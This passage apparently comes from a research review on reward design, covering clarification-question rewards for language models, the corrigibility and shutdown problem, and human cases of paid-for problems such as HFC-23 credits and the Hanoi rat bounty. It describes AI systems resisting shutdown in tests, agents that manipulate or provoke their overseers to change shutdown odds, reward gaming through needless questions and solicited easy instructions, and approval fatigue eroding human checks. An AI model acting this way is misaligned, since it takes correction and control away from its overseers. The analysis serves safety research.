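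Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, built a test in which a question has no value of its own. A shopper refers to something in a shop, such as "that jacket", and the model has to identify it from a list of the items the shopper could mean. The model can ask about up to three attributes, such as brand or price, and a program answers truthfully. A right identification earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and each question costs 0.1, so

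average reward = 2 × accuracy − 1 − 0.1 × average number of questions.

Asking a question increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. With two possible jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one earns 0.9. With only one possible jacket, answering immediately earns 1, and asking first reduces that to 0.9. If a developer added a bonus of 0.3 for every question, asking three unnecessary questions about that one jacket would raise the reward from 1 to 1.6.

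Khebour and Krishnaswamy first tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without further training, telling it only that it was a shopping assistant. It asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that didn't need one and failed to ask in 73.9% of those that did. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for a policy of never asking. The reward formula implies that the model asked about 0.78 questions per conversation, which lowered its reward by 0.078. Slightly lower accuracy accounts for the remaining 0.02 of the gap.

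Most of these questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, and only a few asked which item the shopper meant. The experiment gave no bonus for asking them. Language models can therefore ask many needless questions even without a bonus for asking.

Training can produce a policy that asks only when the request is ambiguous. A copy of the model trained to imitate ideal behaviour asked a question in every ambiguous conversation and in no clear one, and scored 0.938. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's own method, that copy proposes a question and an answer, and reinforcement learning is used only to choose between them. This method scored 0.940, and over 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one item is still possible. Most of the mistakes in the other reinforcement learning runs came from asking too little. One GRPO run stopped asking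 second questions and ended at 0.881.

Deciding whether to ask a question is easier in this test than it usually is, because the list for a clear request has only one item. The models were also trained on many cases where they didn't need to ask, since about two-thirds of the training conversations needed no question.

### Paying for information

Most tasks don't come with a list that shrinks visibly after each reply. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, estimate the value of a reply with a frozen reference model, a copy of the language model that stays the same throughout training. The reference model estimates how probable the known correct answer is, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed:

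information gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

The reward for the question is 0.3 times this gain. If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or 1.10, and the reward is 0.33. If the model asks about something the conversation has already settled, the reply barely changes the probability and the reward is close to zero.

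These rewards add up much as they do in potential-based shaping. Suppose one reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and another raises it to 0.9. The total gain is log(0.9/0.2), about the same as if a single question had drawn out both facts, so splitting a question in two adds little or no reward. The method weakens this protection by limiting each gain to between −0.5 and 2. A confusing reply that lowers the logarithm by 2 therefore subtracts only 0.5, while a later reply that repairs the damage adds the full 2. A model could increase its reward through such confusion, although nothing in the results suggests that one did.

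The information reward scores the questions a model asks, so it can't help a model that never asks any. Li and colleagues therefore added a bonus that depends on whether people had labelled the user's query as ambiguous.

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on queries about financial reports, with GPT-4o playing the user, and switched each reward on and off. They also rewarded every version for its final answer. The last column shows how closely the words of that answer match the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

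| Rewards added | Asks on ambiguous queries | Asks on clear queries | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Rewarding information alone did not change how often the model asked needless questions. Adding the ambiguity bonus raised the share of clear queries on which it asked one from 3.6% to 26.0%, even though the bonus subtracts 0.3 each time this happens. Only about 16% of the queries in this collection are ambiguous, so most of the added questions were needless. Per 1,000 queries, the bonus led the model to ask a question in roughly 112 more conversations that needed one and 188 more that did not.

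The size of the bonus may explain this. Asking is worth 0.6 more than not asking on an ambiguous query and 0.3 less on a clear one, so a model should ask whenever it estimates the chance of ambiguity at more than one third. Adding a 0.3 bonus for rightly not asking would raise that threshold to one half. Li and colleagues left this bonus out so that only models that clarify ambiguous queries would receive a positive bonus, but leaving it out makes asking more attractive in doubtful cases.

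Much of the excess may therefore come from sensible behaviour under uncertainty. Another possible cause, suggested by the false alarms about Python functions, is that rewarding questions about ambiguous queries also makes the model more likely to ask about clear ones. In either case, the model isn't making anything ambiguous in order to ask about it. The percentages come from one run per version, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The habit also seems to have spread only a little, since the model asked for clarification 5.6% and 9.4% of the time on two sets of general-knowledge questions it hadn't trained on.

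Freezing the reference model removes one possible way to game the reward. If the model in training scored its own questions, it could in principle raise the gain by becoming less certain without the reply, much as the robot makes a mess to clean up. When Li and colleagues tried this version, though, the training reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, compared with 0.62 to 0.78 with the frozen reference. The model asked questions on only 23.3% of ambiguous queries, and its answers got worse.

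### Broad questions that draw long replies

In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the model being trained to score its own turns. They reward each turn according to how much the reply changes the model's next action. To measure this, they compare how likely the action is when the model sees the real reply with how likely it is when the model instead sees a message that no information was found. The method doesn't need a known correct answer, so it can also score tasks such as travel planning or customer service.

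A model could ask "Could you tell me more?", get a long reply and change its behaviour a lot in response, without learning anything the task requires. To check for this, Kong and colleagues sorted questions into targeted ones, which ask for a specific item such as an order number, and broad ones, which don't. They then checked which kind was more common among the tenth of turns with the highest information reward.

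They ran the test with and without a safeguard that they call a variance gate. The gate multiplies the information part of the training signal by

1 / (1 + exp(s/T)),

where s is the spread of task scores among several attempts at the same task and T is a constant. When all attempts score the same, the task reward gives no guidance, and the weight is at its maximum of one half. As the scores spread out, the weight falls towards zero and the task reward takes over.

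| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the best-rewarded turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Broad questions among the best-rewarded turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Extra reward for targeted questions, at equal response length | +0.319 | −0.055 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, broad questions earned slightly more reward than targeted ones, and conversations grew by about three turns. This is the best evidence from the experiments with questions that models ask more because asking is rewarded. A longer conversation also gives the model more turns on which to earn the reward, so this is close to an agent causing its own triggers.

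The comparison doesn't show why the gate helps. Removing it may also have increased the total weight on information, in which case a smaller fixed weight might have worked equally well. Kong and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when they made the information reward several times larger. The test also doesn't include a model trained without any information reward, which would show how many broad questions the gated version still adds.

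### Paying for good questions

Rewarding a model for the quality of its questions may not stop it from asking too many, because a well-put question can still be unnecessary. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for asking questions in the required format and for the quality of those questions, which a language model judged on criteria such as relevance and clarity. Every training conversation was built around some ambiguity, and the reward had no penalty for asking too much. The researchers warn that such a design could lead a model to ask long or repetitive questions.

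There was no visible sign of this in simulated booking conversations, where the share of completed tasks rose from 25.6% to 46.2% and the average conversation shrank from 8.12 turns to 5.82. One reason may be that the training scored single decisions within a conversation, so a model couldn't get more reward by prolonging it. But a shorter conversation can still contain needless questions, and the study gives no separate count of them.

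Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, pay for questions only when the final answer is right, a safeguard that a later section takes up. For a right answer after n questions, their reward is

S × [1 + H × (N − n)/(N − 1)] if n is at least 1, and S if n is 0,

where S is the basic payment for a right answer, H is a judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1, and N is the maximum number of questions. With N = 5 and H = 0.8, a right answer earns 1.8S after one question, 1.6S after two and only S after none. Chen and colleagues write that the design rewards direct answers to clear queries. As the formula stands, though, a model that already knows the answer earns more by asking one question first, unless the judge rates that question as worthless. Their main tests begin with deliberately vague requests, where a question is usually due, so they can't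 show whether the model learned this.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask about incomplete bug reports before another system tries to fix the bug. They scored its questions on four measures: the share whose answers aren't already in the report, the share that don't resemble other questions, the share the user can answer, and how much the missing information usually matters for a fix. Because all four are shares or averages, ten good questions score no higher than three good ones.

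The first score also keeps the model from relabelling stated facts as questions. Without it, when the model was told that a build had failed with exit code 1, it asked what exit code the build returned. Such a question scores well on answerability because the user knows the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe this failure but don't say how often it occurred. With all four scores, the model's questions led to a fix in 36.8% of cases, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5's, and the model asked 3.0 questions on average, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The model asked nothing about one report for which two GPT-5 models asked only redundant or unanswerable questions.

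### Is some excess a fair price for safety?

One argument for developers accepting some excess questions, rather than trying to eliminate them, is that a needless question takes only a few seconds, while failing to ask a necessary one can lead to a deleted database. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) partly accept this argument in *One More Turn, Less Regret*. Their benchmark penalizes models for the length of their output and for questions that don't help, but they note that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

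Their results give little reason to think that asking more questions is generally safer, at least for ambiguous factual questions. Llama 4 Scout took 2.14 turns on average and identified what the user meant 79.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.20 turns and was right 79.3% of the time, while K2-Think V2 averaged 4.08 turns and was right only 74.5% of the time. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking, but it shows that a model can ask many more questions without getting better at identifying what the user meant.

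Confirmations need separate treatment, because a predictable reply can still prevent serious harm. Suppose a user approves 99% of an agent's requests to delete a file. The agent can predict nearly every reply, so a reward for information gain would give it almost nothing on average for asking. But if each of the other 1% of deletions would do 1,000 units of harm, asking prevents an average of 10 units per request, which justifies an interruption that does 1 unit of harm. If a wrong deletion would do only 50 units of harm, asking prevents an average of 0.5 units and isn't justified. The reward should therefore depend on how much harm the reply can prevent, as well as how surprising it is.

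This calculation assumes that the user reads the request. People who get many nearly identical requests may start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Suppose a selective agent asks before 80% of dangerous actions and the user reads 90% of its requests, so that together they catch 72% of dangerous actions. An agent that asks before every action makes many more requests, and it catches more dangerous actions only if the user still reads over 72% of those requests. If the user reads only half, the agent that always asks provides less protection.

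Some unnecessary confirmation requests are acceptable when requests are rare and the possible damage is large, since users then have little reason to stop reading them. They are not worthwhile when an agent asks dozens of times a day about actions that are easy to undo. A bonus for each confirmation encourages these frequent, low-stakes requests, because routine confirmations are the easiest to produce.

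The clarification experiments can't show how many questions are too many, because a program or another language model plays the user in all of them, and these simulated users don't get tired of questions. A needless question in training therefore never makes the user less attentive to the next one, and a model can't learn to avoid that harm unless the designer penalizes questions, as Khebour and Krishnaswamy did with a penalty of 0.1 per question. To set a penalty for confirmations, a developer would have to measure how often real users still catch a dangerous request as the number of harmless ones around it grows.

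## Would an AI rewarded for accepting shutdown try to be shut down?

Developers may also reward an AI system for stopping when someone tells it to. The reward then depends on someone giving the order, which a capable system may be able to influence. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) works through this case. The paper calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and uses a shutdown button as the simplest kind of correction.

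In the model, the agent acts, its programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent gets the value of its normal work. If they do, it gets a reward c for shutting down and a smaller reward for carrying on. The agent therefore always does better by shutting down after a press, but the size of c also determines whether it gains from being pressed to shut down.

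Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent can try to talk them out of it, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Either effort lowers the value of its work to 9.

| Payment for shutting down | Leaves the programmers alone | Talks them out of it | Provokes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
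| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

The agent does best by leaving the programmers alone when c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If influencing them lowered the value of the work by only 0.1, that range would shrink to roughly 9.78 to 10.03, and if it didn't lower the value at all, c would have to be exactly 10. In the terms used earlier, the gap makes the agent obey after a press, and the level determines whether it tries to cause or prevent one.

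Soares and colleagues think that setting the reward for shutdown too high could be very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it.

A fixed reward for accepting shutdown also stops matching the value of the agent's work when that value changes. A reward of 10 gives the agent a reason to prevent shutdown if its work becomes worth 30, and a reason to provoke shutdown if its work becomes worth only 4.

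### A payment that makes up the difference

The usual remedy is to adjust the reward for shutdown as the agent's prospects change. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. But if the AI valued its own destruction as highly as success, disabling the detonator would complicate its plan and gain it nothing.

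In Soares and colleagues' version, the agent receives a compensating payment after a press:

compensation = E[value of work, given no press] − E[value of shutting down, given a press],

where both expected values depend on the agent's first action. If the work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the compensation is 8. If the work becomes worth 30, the compensation rises to 28. The agent expects the same total with or without a press, so it would not give up any work to change the chance of one. It still shuts down after a press, because the compensation depends only on what it did earlier and refusing can't increase it.

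*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes one aim of such methods as making rewards depend on an event without motivating the agent to manipulate the event's probability. The designer of a compliance bonus has the same aim.

Some learning methods need no compensation when people interrupt an agent by overriding its actions. The essay *Indifference and compensatory rewards* explains that an off-policy method, such as Q-learning, estimates what actions are worth regardless of the policy the agent is following, so an interruption doesn't lower its estimates. A 2017 experiment by Leike and colleagues, described in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), fits this explanation. An agent based on Q-learning allowed interruption, while one trained with A2C, which, like GRPO, adjusts the policy directly,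 learned to resist.

### An indifferent agent neglects its button

Suppose an agent writes the control software for the machines on a building site. Making the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button takes extra effort, which lowers the value of the work from 10 to 9.9. Without that effort, the machines would keep running after a press and do 1,000 units of damage.

| Software | Work, if no press | Shutting down, before compensation | Compensation | Total after a press |
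|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the machines | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Doesn't halt them | 10 | −998 | 1,008 | 10 |

The compensation cancels the damage, so the agent doesn't make the effort. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens however little effort the agent saves and however large the damage. An indifferent agent has no reason to put any effort into keeping its button working or making sure that systems it builds obey the button.

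*Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which indifference is still enough. Among other things, the way the agent normally works must leave people watchful and able to shut down everything it has built, and caution must leave the agent no worse off. The building site fails the last condition by 0.1. Soares and colleagues grant that a later version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure, but its agents still act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them into bad gambles.

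### Shutting down on bad news

Compensation can give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. In another of Soares and colleagues' examples, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected payoff is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of work, given no press, is 10. The compensation raises the value of a press to match, so the agent gets 10 however the coin lands. An agent that can't build an arm might instead commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button for it.

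Armstrong's original formula avoids this result because it compares only outcomes that share the same history up to a random event, such as a quantum measurement. Suppose a press starts a random draw that nearly always shuts the agent down. After tails, the compensation is what the agent would have earned if the draw had spared it, which is nothing. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching. The draw must occasionally spare the agent, or there would be no surviving case to compare with.

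But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that comparing outcomes so late can give the agent a reason to avoid the button. It examines a version in which the compensation equals whatever the agent expects once it has reached the button. If an inspection that could end in a press would reduce the agent's work from 10 units to 7, the compensation is only 7, and the agent gains 3 by avoiding the inspection. The paper suggests setting the compensation to what the agent would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. That is close to Soares and colleagues' formula, so it brings back the problem with the coin.

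Other proposals don't require the exact balance. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which calls the balance nearly impossible to achieve, describes an AI that prefers to keep running but has duties to comply with a press of the shutdown button and not to interfere with one. It concedes that such a system would be motivated to look for loopholes in its duties. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify any goal so that the agent obeys a press and has no reason to prevent or cause one. An extension covers new agents that the agent creates. The agent learns to act as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, but accepts the request when it comes.

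Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because encouraging one may be desirable when the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent perfectly indifferent to shutdown would have no reason to spend any effort warning people in that case.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. Developers would block its way to shutdown until it had done useful work. For example, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe that opens only with a cryptographic code, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson also think this goal would be considerably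 easier to train than an exact balance, because developers can reward the AI each time it presses the button.

If nothing stops such an agent from shutting down, it does no work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises a 2016 model by Martin and colleagues in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. The best policy is to shut down immediately. Similarly, Jena and colleagues' agents, whose rewards were always negative, finished tasks just to stop the losses.

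If there are obstacles to being shut down, the AI may find that bad behaviour is the quickest way past them. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals but produces disturbing ones until people turn it off. They regard this as a fault in the obstacles, and a fairly safe one, because the AI ends up turned off and its developers can try again. They also suggest a slow shutdown, in which developers cut the AI's computing power until it can't misbehave but is still running.

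Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to an AI with a discount factor of 0.9 per day. Five days of useful work followed by shutdown are worth 5.9. Misbehaving is worth 9 if it gets the AI shut down tomorrow, but only 4.3 if shutdown takes eight days, in which case the AI does better by working.

The argument is more convincing for disturbing pictures than for serious harm. A slow shutdown can stop further misbehaviour but can't undo damage, and developers learn that the obstacles were badly designed only after the AI has exploited them. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking AI only to test how developers build such systems, and deploying AI with other goals. The deployed systems would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but they would also lack the tripwire.

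Training could also teach a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI rewarded for pressing the shutdown button might come to value the pressing itself, and disable the button so it can keep pressing it without being shut down. It might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down. An AI with either goal would create repeated chances to earn the reward, like the robot that dumps its dirt to clean it up again.

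*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of doing useful work if it fails to get itself shut down. It warns that the AI must not shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first release other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

### Preferences that leave the length of life out

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls the exact balance a "knife edge". If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, the slightest improvement to either normally makes it prefer that one. To avoid this, Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either of them. Similarly, an agent could prefer some lives to others of the same length, but have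 no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Together with some further conditions, this pattern implies that when the agent is uncertain how long it will run before shutdown, it adds up what it would earn at each possible length and ignores how likely each length is.

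Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being shut down after one day, having earned 4, and a 50% chance of being shut down after two days, having earned 10. It can raise its chance of lasting two days to 90% by accepting 1 less in either case.

| | Earned if shut down after one day | Earned if shut down after two days | Expected earnings | Sum that Thornley's agent compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the odds alone | 4 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
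| Pays to delay shutdown | 3 | 9 | 8.4 | 12 |

Unlike an agent that maximises expected earnings, Thornley's agent doesn't pay to make late shutdown more likely. The same holds if the earnings are reversed, so that early shutdown brings 10 and late shutdown 4. Paying 1 to make early shutdown more likely would raise expected earnings from 7 to 8.4, but would again lower the sum of the early and late earnings from 14 to 12. In theory, then, the agent would neither resist shutdown nor pay to cause it.

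Someone can offer an agent with incomplete preferences a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free, which might give it a reason to complete its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and colleagues tested the idea on agents that collect coins in a small grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. A coin of value c earns

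λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is 0.9, i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. After two short runs, the best short run earns 0.90 and the best long run 1.11. An agent with no memory can't take turns between lengths, so its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as much as it can.

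Neutrality measures how randomly an agent chose between lengths, with a maximum of 1 in a grid with two lengths. Agents with ordinary rewards scored 0.20 and nearly always delayed shutdown, while agents with the new reward scored 0.99. Usefulness, the share of coins an agent collected out of those available at the length it chose, was 0.94 with ordinary rewards and 0.90 with the new one.

Dividing by m balances the lengths against each other, but the choice stayed fairly random even when the balance was only approximate. When Thornley and colleagues left out the division and varied the value of one coin from a tenth to ten times that of the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5.

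In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained neural-network agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. On the test grids, neutrality was about 0.75, and the agents were 11% or 18% more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the training method. The researchers think random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long runs. Their post *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a test with 500 new prompts in which the model could accept a lower score at every length in exchange for a better chance of a late shutdown. As in the example above, making this trade always raised the expected score.

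| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training prompts contained no uncertain outcomes, so the models had applied what they learned to a new kind of choice. But they still gave paying a probability of 23% to 30%, while a neutral agent would never pay. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying it would have raised its score at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid delaying shutdown in general.

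The test covered only whether a model would sacrifice something to delay shutdown. Neutrality should also stop a model from making sacrifices to hasten shutdown, but a model that has learned not to do the first may not have learned not to do the second. Reversing the prompts, so that an earlier shutdown raises the expected score, would show whether it has.

The method doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep control over the systems it creates. The researchers acknowledge that a neutral agent would create other agents if it benefited from doing so at every length. They reply that its copies would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't benefit from hiding what it was doing.

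Thorstad objects that neutrality can reduce performance by any amount. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. Thornley replies that real tasks have uncertain lengths, so an agent can take the odds of shutdown as given and still work well. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

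Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies the downsides. In a test by Schlatter and colleagues, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs after learning that their next command would shut them down. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues didn't train the models with a reward for shutting down, so their results don't show whether such a reward would make models seek shutdown.

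### Soliciting easy instructions

The same reasoning applies to an AI that values obeying instructions. It can obey only if someone gives it an instruction, so it may gain by prompting people to give it easy ones. This concern is theoretical. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) makes the closest published argument, which is that an agent that lets people amend its goals has an incentive to manipulate them into amendments that remove obstacles to a higher score, even if those amendments are dangerous. Soliciting easy instructions would be a milder version, in which the agent influences what people ask for without changing its own goals.

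Suppose an assistant has 20 steps and earns one point for each instruction it carries out. Carrying out two hard instructions of ten steps each earns 2 points. It can earn 10 if it repeatedly spends one step asking "Shall I rename this file?" and one step renaming it. Rewarding the share of instructions it carries out doesn't remove the incentive to solicit easy ones. An assistant that carries out one of two hard instructions scores 50%, but if it also solicits eight easy ones and carries them out, it scores 90%.

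Indifference could help in principle by adjusting the reward so that the assistant expects the same total whether or not an instruction arrives. But the assistant would then have no reason to keep open the channel through which people instruct it, which is another form of the building-site problem.

The model in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping test made many offers of help without any bonus, so offers alone wouldn't show that an assistant is soliciting instructions. A developer could train the assistant with and without the reward for obedience and compare how often it offers help. The developer could also check whether it makes more offers when it has a hard instruction to carry out.

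## Do people create the situations they are paid to deal with?

No published experiment has shown a language model seeking easy work for the reward, but factories and rat catchers have had similar opportunities. In the best-documented case, factories earned money by destroying a waste gas. Their monitoring data strongly suggest that they produced extra gas to destroy it, much as the cleaning robot dumps dirt to clean it up.

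### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a by-product, HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that they usually release if they have no reason to destroy it. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change created the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which gave projects in developing countries one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the air. Richer countries and their companies bought the credits to meet their own emission limits.

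Destroying one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits because the rules counted that tonne as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide (Munnings, Leard and Bento, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, 2016). Destruction cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*.

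Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and produces waste gas equal to 3% of that. Destroying those 300 tonnes earns 3.51 million credits, worth $35.1 million at $10 each, or $3,510 for every tonne of refrigerant. The refrigerant itself sold for less. Its price in China fell in 2008 from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan per tonne, roughly $2,100 to $1,100, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a campaign group's request to change the crediting rules.

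Factories would have kept releasing the gas unless the payment exceeded the cost of destroying it, and that difference is the gap. But the payment was so much higher than the cost that the level was also positive, so a factory gained by having waste to destroy.

### What the factories did

The CDM's regulators had foreseen some of this and set two limits. A factory could claim credits only up to a maximum ratio of waste to refrigerant, which was the lower of 3% and its own lowest yearly ratio in a past period. It could also claim only for as much refrigerant as it had made in its most productive year of that period. A factory that wanted as many credits as possible would therefore keep its waste at or just above the maximum ratio and make refrigerant up to the yearly limit, after which producing more of either would earn it no more credits.

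Many factories did almost exactly that. Carbon Market Watch examined the monitoring reports of 17 projects and listed 11 that ran at or just above their maximum ratio. Most factories' ratios had varied much more before the scheme began. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its yearly limit. It then cut production or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

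Two factories reached their limits so early that they couldn't earn credits for a whole monitoring period. Both produced much less waste per tonne of refrigerant in that period, and the ratio at one fell to 1.1%. This comparison is the most informative because it shows the same factories with and without the payment, but it covers only two periods. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, likewise found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. Some operators ignored the incentive, though. At three factories the ratio moved above and below the maximum, so they lost credits.

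Russian factories earned credits under a separate scheme, Joint Implementation, which left most approvals to the host country. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that three of the four plants studied by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss had safeguards that the projects later dropped, and the fourth never had any. Waste then rose sharply. At one plant, waste of another greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Useful output didn't rise to match, so growing demand can't explain the extra waste. Schneider estimated that 28 to 33 million of the plants' 54 million credits were excess.

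We can't tell from the data what the managers intended. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says that researchers can't prove fraud and can only point out that production rose as soon as it earned credits. The timing matters more to the question of incentives than whether anyone broke a law.

Munnings and colleagues offer a partial defence of the CDM projects. The limits stayed fixed while demand for refrigerant was growing, so factories probably destroyed some gas for which they received no credit. They estimate that this nearly made up for the credits that factories received without reducing emissions. But their estimate assumes that, without the scheme, each factory's emissions would have grown from their 2002 level, when waste averaged 3.2% of output. If more factories could have run near 1.1%, the scheme achieved less than they estimate. Even if the uncredited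 destruction fully offset the credits given without reductions, the payments could still have led factories to make extra waste.

### Changing the payment

The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, as Carbon Market Watch (2011) recounts. A later version lowered the default maximum ratio from 3% to 1%, though the campaign group had asked for 0.2%. The table shows how much the factory in the example would earn under each maximum, at $10 per credit, if it destroyed all its waste.

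| Maximum ratio | Income with 3% waste | Income with 1.1% waste | Lost by cutting waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $35.1 million | $12.9 million | $22.2 million |
| 1% | $11.7 million | $11.7 million | 0 |
| 0.2% | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | 0 |

A maximum below what any factory achieves removes the reason to run a wasteful process. But at 1%, each tonne of refrigerant still brings in $1,170 of credits, about its lowest price in 2008, so a factory may still make refrigerant that nobody needs. At 0.2%, each tonne brings in $234. Destroying the gas would still be worthwhile, since Carbon Market Watch put the running cost at under $0.10 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about $350,000 a year for this factory.

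Governments also acted on their own. China taxed income from the credits at 65%, but every eligible factory still joined, which suggests that the payment far exceeded the cost. New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using these credits from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

### Rat tails and cobras

Bounties on pests are the more familiar example. In 1902 the French authorities in Hanoi feared plague and offered a small payment for each rat. The historian Michael Vann found about a hundred forms documenting the case in a colonial archive and described it in an interview with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. The forms record a few hundred dead rats a day at first, then often 7,000 to 14,000, and more than 20,000 on the peak day, before the count fell to zero by July.

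Residents only had to hand in the tail. After about three months, the authorities found that people were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Smugglers were also bringing rats and other rodents into the city from the surrounding region.

Better inspection could have prevented some of these schemes. An inspector who demanded the whole body would have stopped people from releasing tailless rats, and one who looked closely could have rejected the other rodents. But a farmed rat was still a rat, so its body would have qualified for the bounty. The forms also don't show how many of the rats came from farms, so we can't tell from them whether the bounty increased or reduced the number of rats in Hanoi.

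The evidence for Delhi's cobras is much weaker. Historic UK's *The Cobra Effect* retells the usual story, in which the colonial government paid for dead cobras, people bred them for the money, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. The economist Horst Siebert used the story as a general example of incentives that backfire. Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned* calls the bounty "supposed". FunFactz, a trivia site and therefore a poor authority, says that a 2025 inquiry by the Friends of Snakes Society found no records of cobra breeding from the time. Until someone produces a document that supports the story, it is safer to treat it as a parable.

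### A bonus for ignoring the AI

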